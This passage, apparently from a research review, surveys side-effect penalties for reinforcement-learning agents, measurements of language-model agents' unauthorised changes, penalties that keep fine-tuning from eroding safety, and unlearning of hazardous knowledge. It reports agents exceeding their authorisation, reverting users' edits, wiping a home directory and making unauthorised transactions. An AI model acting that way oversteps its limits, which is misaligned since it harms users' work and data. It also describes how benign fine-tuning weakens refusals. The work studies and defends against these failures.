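They also tested a plain state-change penalty, which penalises the agent for every cell that differs from its starting value. In the three still worlds it limited side effects well, and on two of them it did better than attainable utility preservation, though its agents earned less reward. In a still world the agent causes nearly every change, so counting all changes comes close to counting changes to green cells. On append-spawn the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The spawners kept changing the world and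 the agent was penalised for those changes, as in the sushi world of Krakovna and colleagues.

Another variant replaced the autoencoder with a random projection. Its auxiliary goal was a sum of the pixels in the shrunken view, each multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 1. On append-spawn, this variant removed 48% of the side effects and matched the main method's reward. It did no better than using no penalty on prune-still-easy.

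### More goals and a larger penalty

In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and sets of four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers. One would expect a larger variety of goals to protect more things, and in the small grid worlds where Turner had first tested the method, adding random goals reduced side effects. One of those worlds needed about five goals.

Side effects also mostly rose as the encoder kept more numbers per view. When it kept 4, 16 or 64, the researchers combined them into a single goal using random weights. Goals built from more numbers were harder to learn, so the value network's estimates were probably poorer. A referee in the NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer goal from that of a badly trained network. However, when every episode took place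 in a new level, an encoder with 16 numbers showed signs of substantially reducing side effects without losing reward.

A stronger penalty helped only up to a point. With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so a large enough λ makes inaction the best policy whatever the auxiliary goal is.

### Where the values are

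The penalty contains no information about green cells, but the score counts only green cells. In the notation C(d) = Σ_b w_b D_b(d), the score gives green patterns a weight of 1 and everything else, including yellow cells and crates, a weight of 0. Turner and colleagues explicitly assume a true reward function that includes people's preferences about the green patterns, and they use the score to check whether the agent can still satisfy that function.

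If the designers had cared about yellow cells instead, the random exploration, autoencoder, penalty and trained agent would all have been the same, and only the agent's score would have changed. The experiment therefore shows that this penalty protects green cells in these levels to varying degrees. Whether it protects what people value elsewhere depends on whether the encoder's number also changes when those things change.

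Nobody reports what the autoencoder's single number represented. An autoencoder that compresses an image to one number will keep whatever most helps it reconstruct the image, which favours features that cover many pixels and vary a lot. Leaving out a fragile object that covers two pixels adds almost nothing to the error. The encoder also worked from grey images, so it could tell green from red only by brightness. If the number mainly reflected how many living cells were in view, the penalty would discourage the agent from destroying cells of any colour, including the red ones it is supposed to destroy in prune-still-easy. That might explain the weak result on that task, but no one has tested it.

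The discount factor introduces another default weight, because choosing it to make learning stable also sets how much the penalty counts slow damage. With a factor of 0.97 per step, a loss that begins a hundred steps after the action counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. But the score is measured only at the end of the episode, and on append-still the penalised agent's episodes lasted about 780 steps on average.

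### Can one goal stand in for the others?

Turner and colleagues suspect that a single arbitrary goal was enough because attainable value is strongly correlated across goals, so an action that makes the world worse for most goals usually makes it worse for any particular one. Destroying a pattern removes options, which harms a wide range of goals, probably including both the auxiliary goal and the goal that people really have.

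This is an empirical claim that may well hold in many environments. For example, an agent that breaks its own wheels becomes less able to achieve almost any goal. But the correlation is also the argument's basis for choosing what to protect, since a loss to an arbitrary goal counts as evidence of a loss to people. That inference works only if people's goals resemble the typical goal in the relevant respect. Correlation among randomly chosen goals can't establish this, because human preferences are not a random draw.

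The results also give some reason to doubt that the correlation is strong. If nearly any goal would work, the random projection should have worked about as well as the encoder's number, but on most tasks it barely reduced side effects. Adding goals should also have been harmless, but it wasn't. Poorly trained value networks could explain both findings, so the findings don't refute the hypothesis. One of the NeurIPS referees found an earlier version of the explanation unconvincing and complained that it confused differences between goals with differences between actions.

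The correlation fails for things that few possible goals depend on. For example, a robot might be painting a door frame that has pencil marks of a child's height over the years, where only one of 100 possible goals involves the marks. Driving to the door uses battery power, which lowers attainable value by 0.1 for every goal. Painting over the marks lowers it by a further 1 only for the goal that involves them, which adds 0.01 to the average loss. A careful job that leaves the marks visible earns 0.40, and a quick job that covers them earns 0.45.

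| λ | Stay put | Careful job | Quick job | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 | quick job |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | quick job |
| 6 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.21 | stay put |

No value of λ makes the robot do the careful job, because λ has to exceed 5 before the robot prefers careful work to quick work, and by then it would rather not move. If the designer had drawn one goal at random, as in SafeLife, the penalty would have missed the marks 99 times out of 100. As with the bucket, the remedy is a larger weight on the goal that involves the marks. If that goal has a fifth of the total weight and λ is 1, the careful job still scores 0.30 and the quick one falls to 0.15.

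Even with a perfect correlation, the penalty could miss some side effects, because Q_i measures what the agent could achieve, not what others could. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that hardly alter its own prospects, and the penalty would miss these. The random exploration is also a practical obstacle outside a game, because a hundred thousand random actions in a factory would cause the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

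### Penalties for agents that use tools

Since 2020, much of the concern about side effects has moved to language-model agents, which edit files, send email and manage calendars. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, observe that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by evaluating the agents. Some researchers have recently also trained or constrained agents to avoid side effects. They borrow from the older penalties but now name what the penalty should protect.

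*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the closest descendant of this penalty, Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|, where a₀ is a cautious default action. Each q_i is a small language model's score for one concern, such as harm, honesty or fairness, instead of the attainable value for a random goal. In a text adventure game, the penalty cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and left the reward about the same. The penalty's strength, λ, rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so the user chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of guessing λ. The five concerns still count equally. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes an explicit ranking, with a version of attainable utility preservation below deferring to people, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth, but above the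 task.

Recent work has also returned to the plain state-change penalty. *StateForge* (2026) describes a training reward that is highest only when the agent makes exactly the requested changes and no others. This avoids the trouble with spawners because the agent works in a simulated environment where the intended final state is known, but someone still has to write the rules for which differences between two states count. *RLVP* (2026) describes a narrower scheme that rewards the outcome and separately penalises steps that break a stated rule, such as deleting a whole directory. In tests with real shell commands, it reduced harmful actions roughly sixfold compared with rewarding the outcome alone, though the small model tested rarely completed the tasks under either scheme.

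For language-model agents, researchers can define a side effect as any change the user has not authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 office tasks, each with a list of authorised changes, and counts any other change as collateral damage. Eleven models from early 2026 went beyond their authorisation in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was about twice as high when the target belonged to a recurring series or had linked records in another tool, so the structure of the environment matters here as it did in the grid worlds. The measure deliberately ignores severity, so a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer.

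Kovalenko and Redchych build the judgement about severity into the tools. Each tool in their simulated office declares whether it reads, writes or destroys, and the agent must ask before doing anything destructive. They class sending an email as destructive, although it only adds a message to the mailbox, because recipients cannot unread it. In their tests, small models that had learned to ask first carried the habit over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Models that had not seen the declarations tied the habit to the names of the tools they had trained on.

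OpenAI's coding agents show why this matters outside a simulation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. The company therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training instead of extra cautious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the family's largest model, scored 0.83 for not overwriting users' work, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor. Both scored 0.44 for preserving users' work while also completing the task correctly. That same month, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. Running with full access and no sandbox, the model had tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory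 and wiped the whole home directory. A test built around users' edits gives little warning of such mistakes.

OpenAI's later tests cover more kinds of damage and report them separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks that the agent could complete safely, but that involved ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, down from 2.9%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was still 6.8%.

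## Penalties that keep fine-tuning from eroding safety

The penalties for agents limit changes to the environment. Developers use similar penalties during fine-tuning to limit changes inside the model, because training a chat model on harmless material can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 100 school mathematics problems. Another model rated the harmfulness of its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.24 before fine-tuning to 3.42 after.

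### A spring on every parameter

The standard remedy is older than chat models. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

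Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i after the network has learned A, and F_i is that parameter's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for A. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each parameter back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters where a small movement would change the network's answers on A more.

The DeepMind researchers tested this on a network that learned to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one fixed order, then a second, then a third. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting, but left the network too little freedom to learn the new versions properly. When the Fisher matrix set the strength of the penalty on each weight, the network learned the new versions and could still read the old ones.

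In this formula, λ is a value judgement about how much the old task matters relative to the new one, while the F_i are measured. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared the Fisher matrices of different tasks, an early measurement of entanglement. Two tasks that differed in only a few pixels relied on similar parameters throughout the network. Tasks with very different pixel shuffles relied on separate parameters in the early layers but shared those near the output, because both needed the same ten digit labels.

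In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated a language model's safety training as task A and a customer's fine-tuning data as task B. They adapted six methods for reducing forgetting, including elastic weight consolidation, and tested them on three customer tasks and three model families. The methods consistently let fewer harmful requests succeed than ordinary fine-tuning did. The best method, dark experience replay, stores unsafe prompts and the safe model's raw output scores for them, then penalises the model during fine-tuning for departing from those scores. It measures damage on the prompts themselves, whereas elastic weight consolidation predicts damage from changes in the parameters.

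### The alignment ellipsoid

Springs on single parameters ignore the way changes to two parameters can reinforce or cancel each other. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) moved from single parameters towards directions. It splits each update into a part that is critical to alignment and a remainder, and applies a Fisher penalty to the critical part. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, use a Fisher matrix for alignment as a whole. They write the loss of alignment from an update d as

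½ dᵀF_A d

where F_A is the Fisher matrix of an "alignment distribution". The updates that keep this loss below a limit ε form an ellipsoid around the current parameters, long in the directions that hardly affect alignment and short in the others.

Suppose F_A has entries of 100 and 1 for two parameters and zeros elsewhere, and ε is 0.5. The ellipsoid then extends 0.1 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Moving the second parameter by 0.9 stays within the limit, but moving the first by 0.3 gives a penalty of 4.5, nine times the limit.

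Batra and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-3-8B with 30 tasks, and its predictions matched the actual loss of alignment with an R² of 0.991. The diagonal version, which amounts to a set of springs, approximated the full matrix with an R² of 0.887. They also derive the alignment tax, which is the performance on the new task that a developer must give up to stay inside the ellipsoid. Another result is a quadratic law for successive updates. In the simplest case, ten equal updates in the same direction, each using 1% of the limit, would together use all of it, so a provider who checks each update separately could miss that the limit has been reached.

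### Someone chooses what counts as alignment

Like any Fisher matrix, F_A depends on the prompts used to compute it. If they are all requests for weapons or malware, an update that makes the model give reckless medical advice may lie well inside the ellipsoid. A good match between predicted and actual loss on those prompts is not evidence about behaviours they don't cover.

Including a behaviour in the alignment distribution may not be enough to protect it either. If medical questions make up 2% of the distribution, an update that causes damage of 5 on them adds only 0.1 to the average, which is within a limit of 0.5. Springer and colleagues avoid this in their theory by giving each skill its own prompts and its own matrix. They count alignment as lost when any critical skill falls below an acceptable threshold. A developer who follows this approach has to set a limit for every skill, which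 is more work but makes the value judgements visible.

In some recent penalties, these judgements come from the model's structure. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) concerns guard models, which screen what other AI systems receive or do. Its penalty protects a set of activation directions and weights each by the average squared activation along it on a chosen safe dataset. The paper presents this as an approximation to Fisher information, but the formula contains no gradient, so a direction gets a large weight if activations along it are large on the safe texts, whether or not the model's decisions depend on it.

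*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses no prompts. In each weight matrix, it penalises changes among the 768 leading singular directions, the ones in which the matrix amplifies its input most. The rationale is that these directions overlap with the sensitive ones. In the first attention layer, a protected block with 5% of the entries captured about 20% of the squared gradients that make up the Fisher matrix. That is four times the share expected by chance, but about 80% still lies outside the block.

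The results on safety were mixed. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.6 on a safety benchmark with the penalty and 57.8 without it, compared with 59.4 before training. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.0 to 70.5 with the penalty and to 70.3 without it. The penalty had a larger effect on Qwen's ability to follow instructions, where it prevented a loss of nearly four points on a test. A developer who wanted to protect safety would have had to include safety in the measurement.

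### The size of a change is a poor guide to harm

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, also from ICML 2026, reports that fine-tuning runs that move a model's parameters a similar distance can differ widely in how much general ability they destroy. It calls this a drift paradox. A small distance is therefore less reassuring than many developers assume. The paper also finds that, under fixed training conditions, progress on the narrow task and loss of general ability follow a shared curve. Many stabilising techniques only slow the model's progress along that curve, so a developer who compares two runs after 500 steps may credit a technique with protecting the model when it has mostly delayed the training. It is fairer to compare the runs when they do equally well on the new task. Runs left the shared curve when their updates turned towards directions of lower curvature.

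In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) held drift in the representations roughly constant and varied the training objective. The model was E5, a text encoder for search that turns texts into vectors so that a query lies near relevant passages. Tonmoy measured drift by counting how many of each query's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same, using a fixed set of queries. Some versions continued E5's original kind of training, matching queries to passages, while others learned to fill in masked words. The last two columns give the change in a ranking score, in percentage points.

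| Change to the model | Neighbours kept | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 97% | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Matching queries to passages | 60% | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in all weights | 57% | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 48% | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, the search passages | 43% | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Apart from the first row, the largest drift was 1.4 times the smallest, while the largest loss on web search was nearly eight times the smallest. Training on masked words did about as much damage with the search passages as with Wikipedia, so the texts were not the cause. The first row is a control, a random parameter change that Tonmoy scaled, layer by layer, to the same size as the change from matching queries to passages. It barely moved the representations.

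The ranking was reversed on BERT, an older encoder originally trained to predict masked words. More masked-word training kept 84% of neighbours and improved medical search by 1.2 points, while training on matching kept only 32% and improved medical search by 16 points.

The match in drift was only approximate, and the two most damaged versions of E5 had also drifted most. These are search encoders, so the experiment does not directly measure loss of safety in chat models. Still, Tonmoy could not have determined from drift scores alone which models had become worse, or whether any had improved.

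Even the ranking of methods by drift depends on which inputs one uses to measure it. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of teaching a model a series of tasks. In one comparison, a method that stores new knowledge in a separate memory changed the representations of generic texts by 6.1%, while a method that merges small trained additions into the model changed them by 30.3%. But the memory method forgot more of its earlier tasks, with an average rise in loss of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the merging method. Drift measured on inputs from the earlier tasks tracked the forgetting.

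Parameters can also keep moving for reasons unrelated to the behaviour that the training removes. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to stop using some previously learned rules. The behaviour disappeared quickly, but the representations of those rules decayed slowly. Over long training, the distance from the original parameters grew with the square root of the number of steps, as it does when steps point in random directions. Steps in a consistent direction would have made the distance grow in proportion to the number of steps.

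*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting changes to only the parameters or only the activations is not enough, so it limits changes to both. This may prevent more kinds of damage, but a developer still has to choose the prompts on which to compare activations.

### How training can bend towards protected directions

If the developer has chosen the right prompts and measured F_A well, a natural defence is to check that the fine-tuning gradient avoids the directions to which F_A is sensitive. Real updates are not random, so they can fall on these directions even when the directions are few and the model has billions of parameters, a case in which a random update would almost certainly miss them. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) defines a ratio that compares how strongly an update falls on the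 old task's sensitive directions with how strongly a random one would. A ratio well above 1 means that training causes much more forgetting than a random change of the same length.

Springer and colleagues explain how training can reach the sensitive directions even when its first step avoids them:

1. A skill such as refusal depends strongly on a few directions and hardly at all on the rest.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient, g, is almost at right angles to those few directions, so the first step does almost no harm.
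3. That step changes the parameters, and the gradient at the new position differs from the old one. The difference depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, the parameters have moved by about −tg + (t²/2)Hg.
4. If Hg has a component in the sensitive directions, the model drifts into them at a rate that grows with time, and the distance grows as t².
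5. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

Fine-tuning can curve into a direction that damages safety even when the first gradient doesn't point that way. For example, let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy, and let the damage to safety be 50y². At the start, x and y are both 0 and only x affects the loss, so the first step of gradient descent leaves y unchanged. Once x has risen, raising y also lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, y is 0 after one step, 0.01 after two, 0.03 after three and 0.06 after four. Over the same steps, the damage rises from 0 to 0.005, 0.045 and then 0.18, which a developer who inspected only the first gradient would miss.

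The proof assumes that the original model is perfectly optimised for each safety skill. Springer and colleagues call this assumption idealised and relax it in an appendix. The proof also assumes that the functions are smooth, that the three conditions in steps 1, 2 and 4 hold, and that training is short and stays near the starting point.

They call the loss of alignment under these conditions "structurally inevitable", but the theorem covers plain gradient descent on the fine-tuning loss, with no penalty during training. In the example, adding the damage 50y² to the loss pulls y back more strongly the further it moves. With small enough steps, the damage is still below 0.001 when x reaches 0.4. The argument is strong against relying on a single check at the start, and it is a reason to re-measure F_A as the model changes, because the sensitive directions can rotate. It does not show that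 a penalty applied throughout training must fail.

Their experiments support parts of the account. The Fisher matrix, which they estimated from 100 safe answers, was concentrated in a few directions. They also scored each finished update by its overlap with this matrix. When they trained all of the parameters, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, which raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. The score also failed to track harm under LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains a small addition to the weights. The bending term Hg required too much computation to calculate, so the central mechanism remains untested in these models. Training also did not always increase harmfulness. With LoRA, Llama's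 harmfulness was 1.10 after training on either the mathematics problems or dialogue summaries, practically the same as before.

### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fine-tuning on a few examples can force changes elsewhere even if the parameters barely move. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other population of inputs. The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent on a few examples moves the parameters almost entirely along the gradients of the outputs at those examples. To produce the new answers, the parameters must move at least some minimum distance, which increases with the gap between the old and new answers. If every direction available to the training also affects outputs on the other population by at least γ (the "tangent-space overlap") per unit of movement,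 then moving that distance causes at least a certain amount of spillover, proportional to γ².

For example, a model might have two parameters, and its output for an input (p, q) might be p times the first parameter plus q times the second. A developer wants to raise the output for (1, 1) by 1. The gradient for that input is (1, 1), so gradient descent raises both parameters by 0.5. This also raises the output for (0, 1) by 0.5, which the developer didn't intend. Penalising the distance the parameters move might shrink the update to (0.4, 0.4). The unintended change then falls to 0.4, but the intended change falls to 0.8, so the ratio between them stays the same.

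The theorem assumes squared-error loss, far fewer examples than parameters, and a model smooth enough to be nearly linear over the small distance its parameters move. Because γ depends on the direction with the least overlap, the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on artificial data with linear models and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover followed the overlap, and in one test it grew as the other population moved further from the training examples. Penalising distance made the parameters move less, but spillover stayed large where overlap was high. They suggest such spillover might explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a language model's behaviour broadly, and say that confirming this would need a more detailed study of real language models.

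### Better prompts or a different model

The two-parameter model has another solution, the update (1, 0), which also raises the output for (1, 1) by 1 but leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged. Gradient descent reaches it if the developer adds a penalty for changes in the output at (0, 1). The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers training on the new examples alone. Similarly, when Awasthi and colleagues trained their small attention model on samples from both populations, its error afterwards was quite small, so the network had enough capacity for both. The replay method that did best for Alssum and colleagues also relies on such capacity. When a network has it, a developer can reduce the damage by choosing prompts that cover the behaviour, giving them enough weight and measuring the model's performance on them throughout training.

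No choice of prompts helps if the input to protect is (2, 2), because every update that raises the output for (1, 1) by 1 raises the output for (2, 2) by 2. A larger protection weight can only reduce the intended change. The developer needs a model that represents the inputs differently. If the representation included a third property, absent from the first input and present in the second, the inputs would become (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The update (0.5, 0.5, −2) would then raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged.

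Language models probably differ in how much room they leave for fine-tuning that doesn't erode safety. When Springer and colleagues trained all the parameters on the 100 mathematics problems, harmfulness rose by 2.18 points on Qwen but only 0.27 on Llama. The two models differ in both size and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. Some researchers try to create this room by training models to keep different kinds of knowledge separate.

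## Choosing what a model must keep when knowledge is removed

Unlike fine-tuning penalties, unlearning is meant to cause some damage, but only to the knowledge in the forget set. Most of what a model knows is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and whether it survives depends largely on how much structure it shares with the knowledge in each set.

### Removing hazardous biology

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) test knowledge closely related to dangerous information, without revealing that information. A model that scores about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

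The researchers made several of their value judgements explicit. They wanted to remove the ability to make weapons but keep general biology, so they targeted expert topics that lie between the two, such as techniques for rebuilding viruses. They mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, out of the questions, because removing it could hurt legitimate users. They also decided not to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

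Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model on hazardous and harmless text together. It minimises

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

M(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M₀(t) is the activation for the same token in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, chosen before training and then kept fixed. The number c sets the length of the target c·u.

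The forget term shrinks as the activations on hazardous text approach c·u, a vector that is unrelated to the text and hard for later layers to process. The retain term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. The number α weights the retain term relative to the forget term. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the researchers set α to 1,200, so an average squared change of 0.01 on the retain set added as much to the loss as an average squared distance of 12 from c·u on the forget set.

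The retain set is the reference sample, and α applies to everything in it. Knowledge absent from the retain set has a protection weight of zero.

### Wikipedia as the retain set

For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers they had used to write the questions. Their retain set contained general biology papers, excluding any that matched keywords from the hazardous topics. But they found that RMU worked better when the retain set covered quite different material, because training on closely related material could teach the model the forgotten knowledge again. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects.

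The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy, in percent, before and after RMU removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity. MMLU is a broad exam covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
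| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The average over all 57 subjects fell by only one point, but the model's virology score fell by 26.5 points, to the level of random guessing. A loss of that size in one subject lowers the average by less than half a point.

Li and colleagues reported this as a fault. They had wanted to keep introductory virology, but acknowledged that with Wikitext as the retain set, the method cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. A nursing student who asks how influenza spreads inside the body therefore gets a worse answer, although nobody decided that the information was too dangerous. Li and colleagues published the biology papers they had left unused so that others could try to improve on this result.

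The loss also depends on the subject. In a separate test, the researchers removed international and professional law from the same model, and its accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, accuracy in econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

One proposal is that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This would give the two groups different protection weights instead of one compromise, though a nursing student would probably still get the public version. Wikitext remains a common retain set, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses it for WMDP.

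### Where the damage falls

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how unlearning affects knowledge of topics that lie between those in the hazardous questions and those in a general exam. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and had a language model write about 350,000 questions on those articles. They then tested versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods.

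All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the hazardous topics, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away. With ELM, it recovered smoothly with distance, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses even on remote topics. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had shown little loss. The accuracy curves were nearly identical on three other model families, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the method.

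Rinberg and colleagues also found that the models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. A developer can therefore damage harmless related knowledge and still leave much of the targeted knowledge in place. The researchers decline to define a good curve because some users may want a broad loss of knowledge that others would consider collateral damage.

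Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, give a mathematical reason for the pattern. They analyse gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a model worse at an example. In a linear model, the extra error this causes on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of the dot product between the representations of the retained and forgotten examples. If both representations have length 1, the extra error is about sixteen times as large for a retained example with a similarity of 0.8 as for one with a similarity of 0.2.

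They then deleted half of the couch photographs from the training data of an image classifier with 100 classes. They compared the results with a model retrained from scratch without those photographs, because a model that has seen fewer couches should recognise them less well. Gradient ascent gave 69.6% accuracy on all test images, close to the retrained model's 72.1%, but 31.0% on couches, compared with the retrained model's 49.6%.

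A model retrained without the data is a suitable standard when someone has asked for their data to be removed. For hazardous or offensive material, a developer may instead want the model to perform as badly as possible, as Cheng, Li and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026). Deciding what counts as forgetting is therefore another value judgement.

Adding examples to the retain set protects those examples more reliably than it protects others like them. Dolgova and Stich prove this for a simple classifier that trains on random labels for the forgotten examples and true labels for the retained ones. For example, suppose each photograph is a pair of numbers and a score above zero means "couch". The retained photograph (1, 0) has a score of 2, and the model retrained on it has parameters (2, 0), so it would also give the deleted photograph (1, 1)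 a score of 2. Training on random labels pushes that score to 0 instead, which changes the parameters to (2, −2). The retained photograph still scores 2, but the score of another couch at (1, 2), which is not in the retain set, falls from 2 to −2.

The proposed remedy is to replace the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on retained neighbours. This gave 97.4% accuracy on the retained couches, compared with 66.6% under gradient ascent and 99.7% after retraining.

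Language models show a similar pattern. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that a model's answers to retain examples worsened more when those examples were closer to the forget set in the model's representation space. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reported that unlearning algorithms do worse when the retain and forget sets overlap more in a model's embedding space.

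The unlearning method can affect whether well-connected facts are more or less likely to survive. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* scores questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how many people or things they name and how closely these are linked to central figures in the source texts. Before unlearning, four language models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of +0.39 to +0.51 between connectedness and recall. One method, which retrains a model to give generic answers, weakened the correlation to between +0.16 and +0.33. Another, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing answers on the retain set, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive.

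The paper's explanation is that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages it repeatedly. To test whether the link is causal, the researchers rewrote questions to name more connected people or things without changing what the questions asked. Recall rose from 11% to 69% under the first method and fell from 13% to 4% under the second. The added names may also have acted as hints, but this would not explain the fall.

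All of these facts belong to the domain that the developer wants to remove, so any fact that survives is a leak. The finding shows that a fact's survival depends on the method as well as on how connected the fact is, but it is not direct evidence of collateral damage.

### When no small step meets both demands

Sometimes the two demands conflict whatever the method. Suppose a developer changes the parameters by a small step d of length at most R. The step should raise the loss on the forget set by at least Q without raising the loss on the retain set. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the two losses, so that the step changes them by about g_f·d and g_r·d. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, prove that, under this linear approximation, no such step exists exactly when

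g_r·g_f > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

Without a retain set, the developer could raise the forget loss by up to R‖g_f‖ in one step. If the forget and retain gradients are less than 90° apart, a step that does not raise the retain loss can achieve at most that amount times the sine of the angle between them. This is 87% of the maximum at 60°, 50% at 30° and 17% at 10°. A developer who wants more than that from one step must accept a higher retain loss.

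The theorem applies to one small step, and the angle can change as training continues. It also treats the retain set as a single average. Suppose the gradient for virology is (1, 0), the same as for the forget set, while the gradient for general text is (0, 1). If the retain set contains only general text, the angle is 90° and there appears to be no conflict. But the step (1, 0), which maximises forgetting, damages virology equally.

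If virology makes up half of the retain set, the average gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the angle falls to 45°. The step (0.71, −0.71) still meets both demands if the developer asks for no more than 71% of the maximum. The loss on virology rises by 0.71 and the loss on general text falls by 0.71, so the average retain loss stays the same. The conflict becomes visible only if the developer sets a separate limit for virology, in which case no step can satisfy both demands.

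### Giving the neighbours more weight

Since neighbours suffer most, Xu and colleagues train on them more often. They rank the retain examples by distance from the forget set, with the nearest first, and give the example at rank k the weight

w = 1 + β max(0, 1 − k/K)

K is the number of examples that count as near, and β sets how much extra weight they get. If K is 100 and β is 2, the nearest example has a weight of 2.98, the fiftieth has a weight of 2, and every example from the hundredth onwards has a weight of 1.

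They tested this on Llama-3-8B with a benchmark for removing real-world facts. Adding the weights raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. Recall of the facts targeted for removal hardly changed. The original model had scored 87.6 on the neighbouring facts, so the weights made up only part of the loss.

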